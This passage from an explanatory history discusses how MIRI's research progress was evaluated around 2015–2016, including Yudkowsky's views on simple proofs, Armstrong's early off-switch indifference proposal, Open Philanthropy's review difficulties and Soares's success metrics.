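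Yudkowsky went further in comments he wrote before the reviews. He regarded a difficult-looking proof as a sign that MIRI's researchers did not yet understand the subject. He thought a method that worked in a real AI would probably have a simple core, and that anyone who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have found it themselves. His example was an AI that is indifferent to being switched off. Yudkowsky wrote that Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for building one "completely failed to work", but he still counted it as progress because it turned a joke about off switches into a problem that people could try to solve.

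This has some merit. The reviewers had to say how long a graduate student would need to reproduce a result, which leaves out the work of thinking of the problem. Mathematicians also value a good definition that makes later proofs easy. But they usually recognise one because other people start using it, and outsiders can't tell whether a simple idea that nobody uses is profound or trivial. Open Philanthropy noted the same difficulty with the reviews. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, so their reaction could not show whether it had.

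MIRI had earlier accepted some academic measures. When someone asked in June 2015 how it judged its own success, Soares listed the number of papers in conferences and journals, with a separate count for prestigious ones, and the number of people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result. The last measure suits a new field better than most because it shows whether anyone else finds the problems worth working on. By 2016 Kumar, Leike and Christiano had co-written papers with MIRI's staff while working elsewhere, although all three had attended its workshops or its colloquium.
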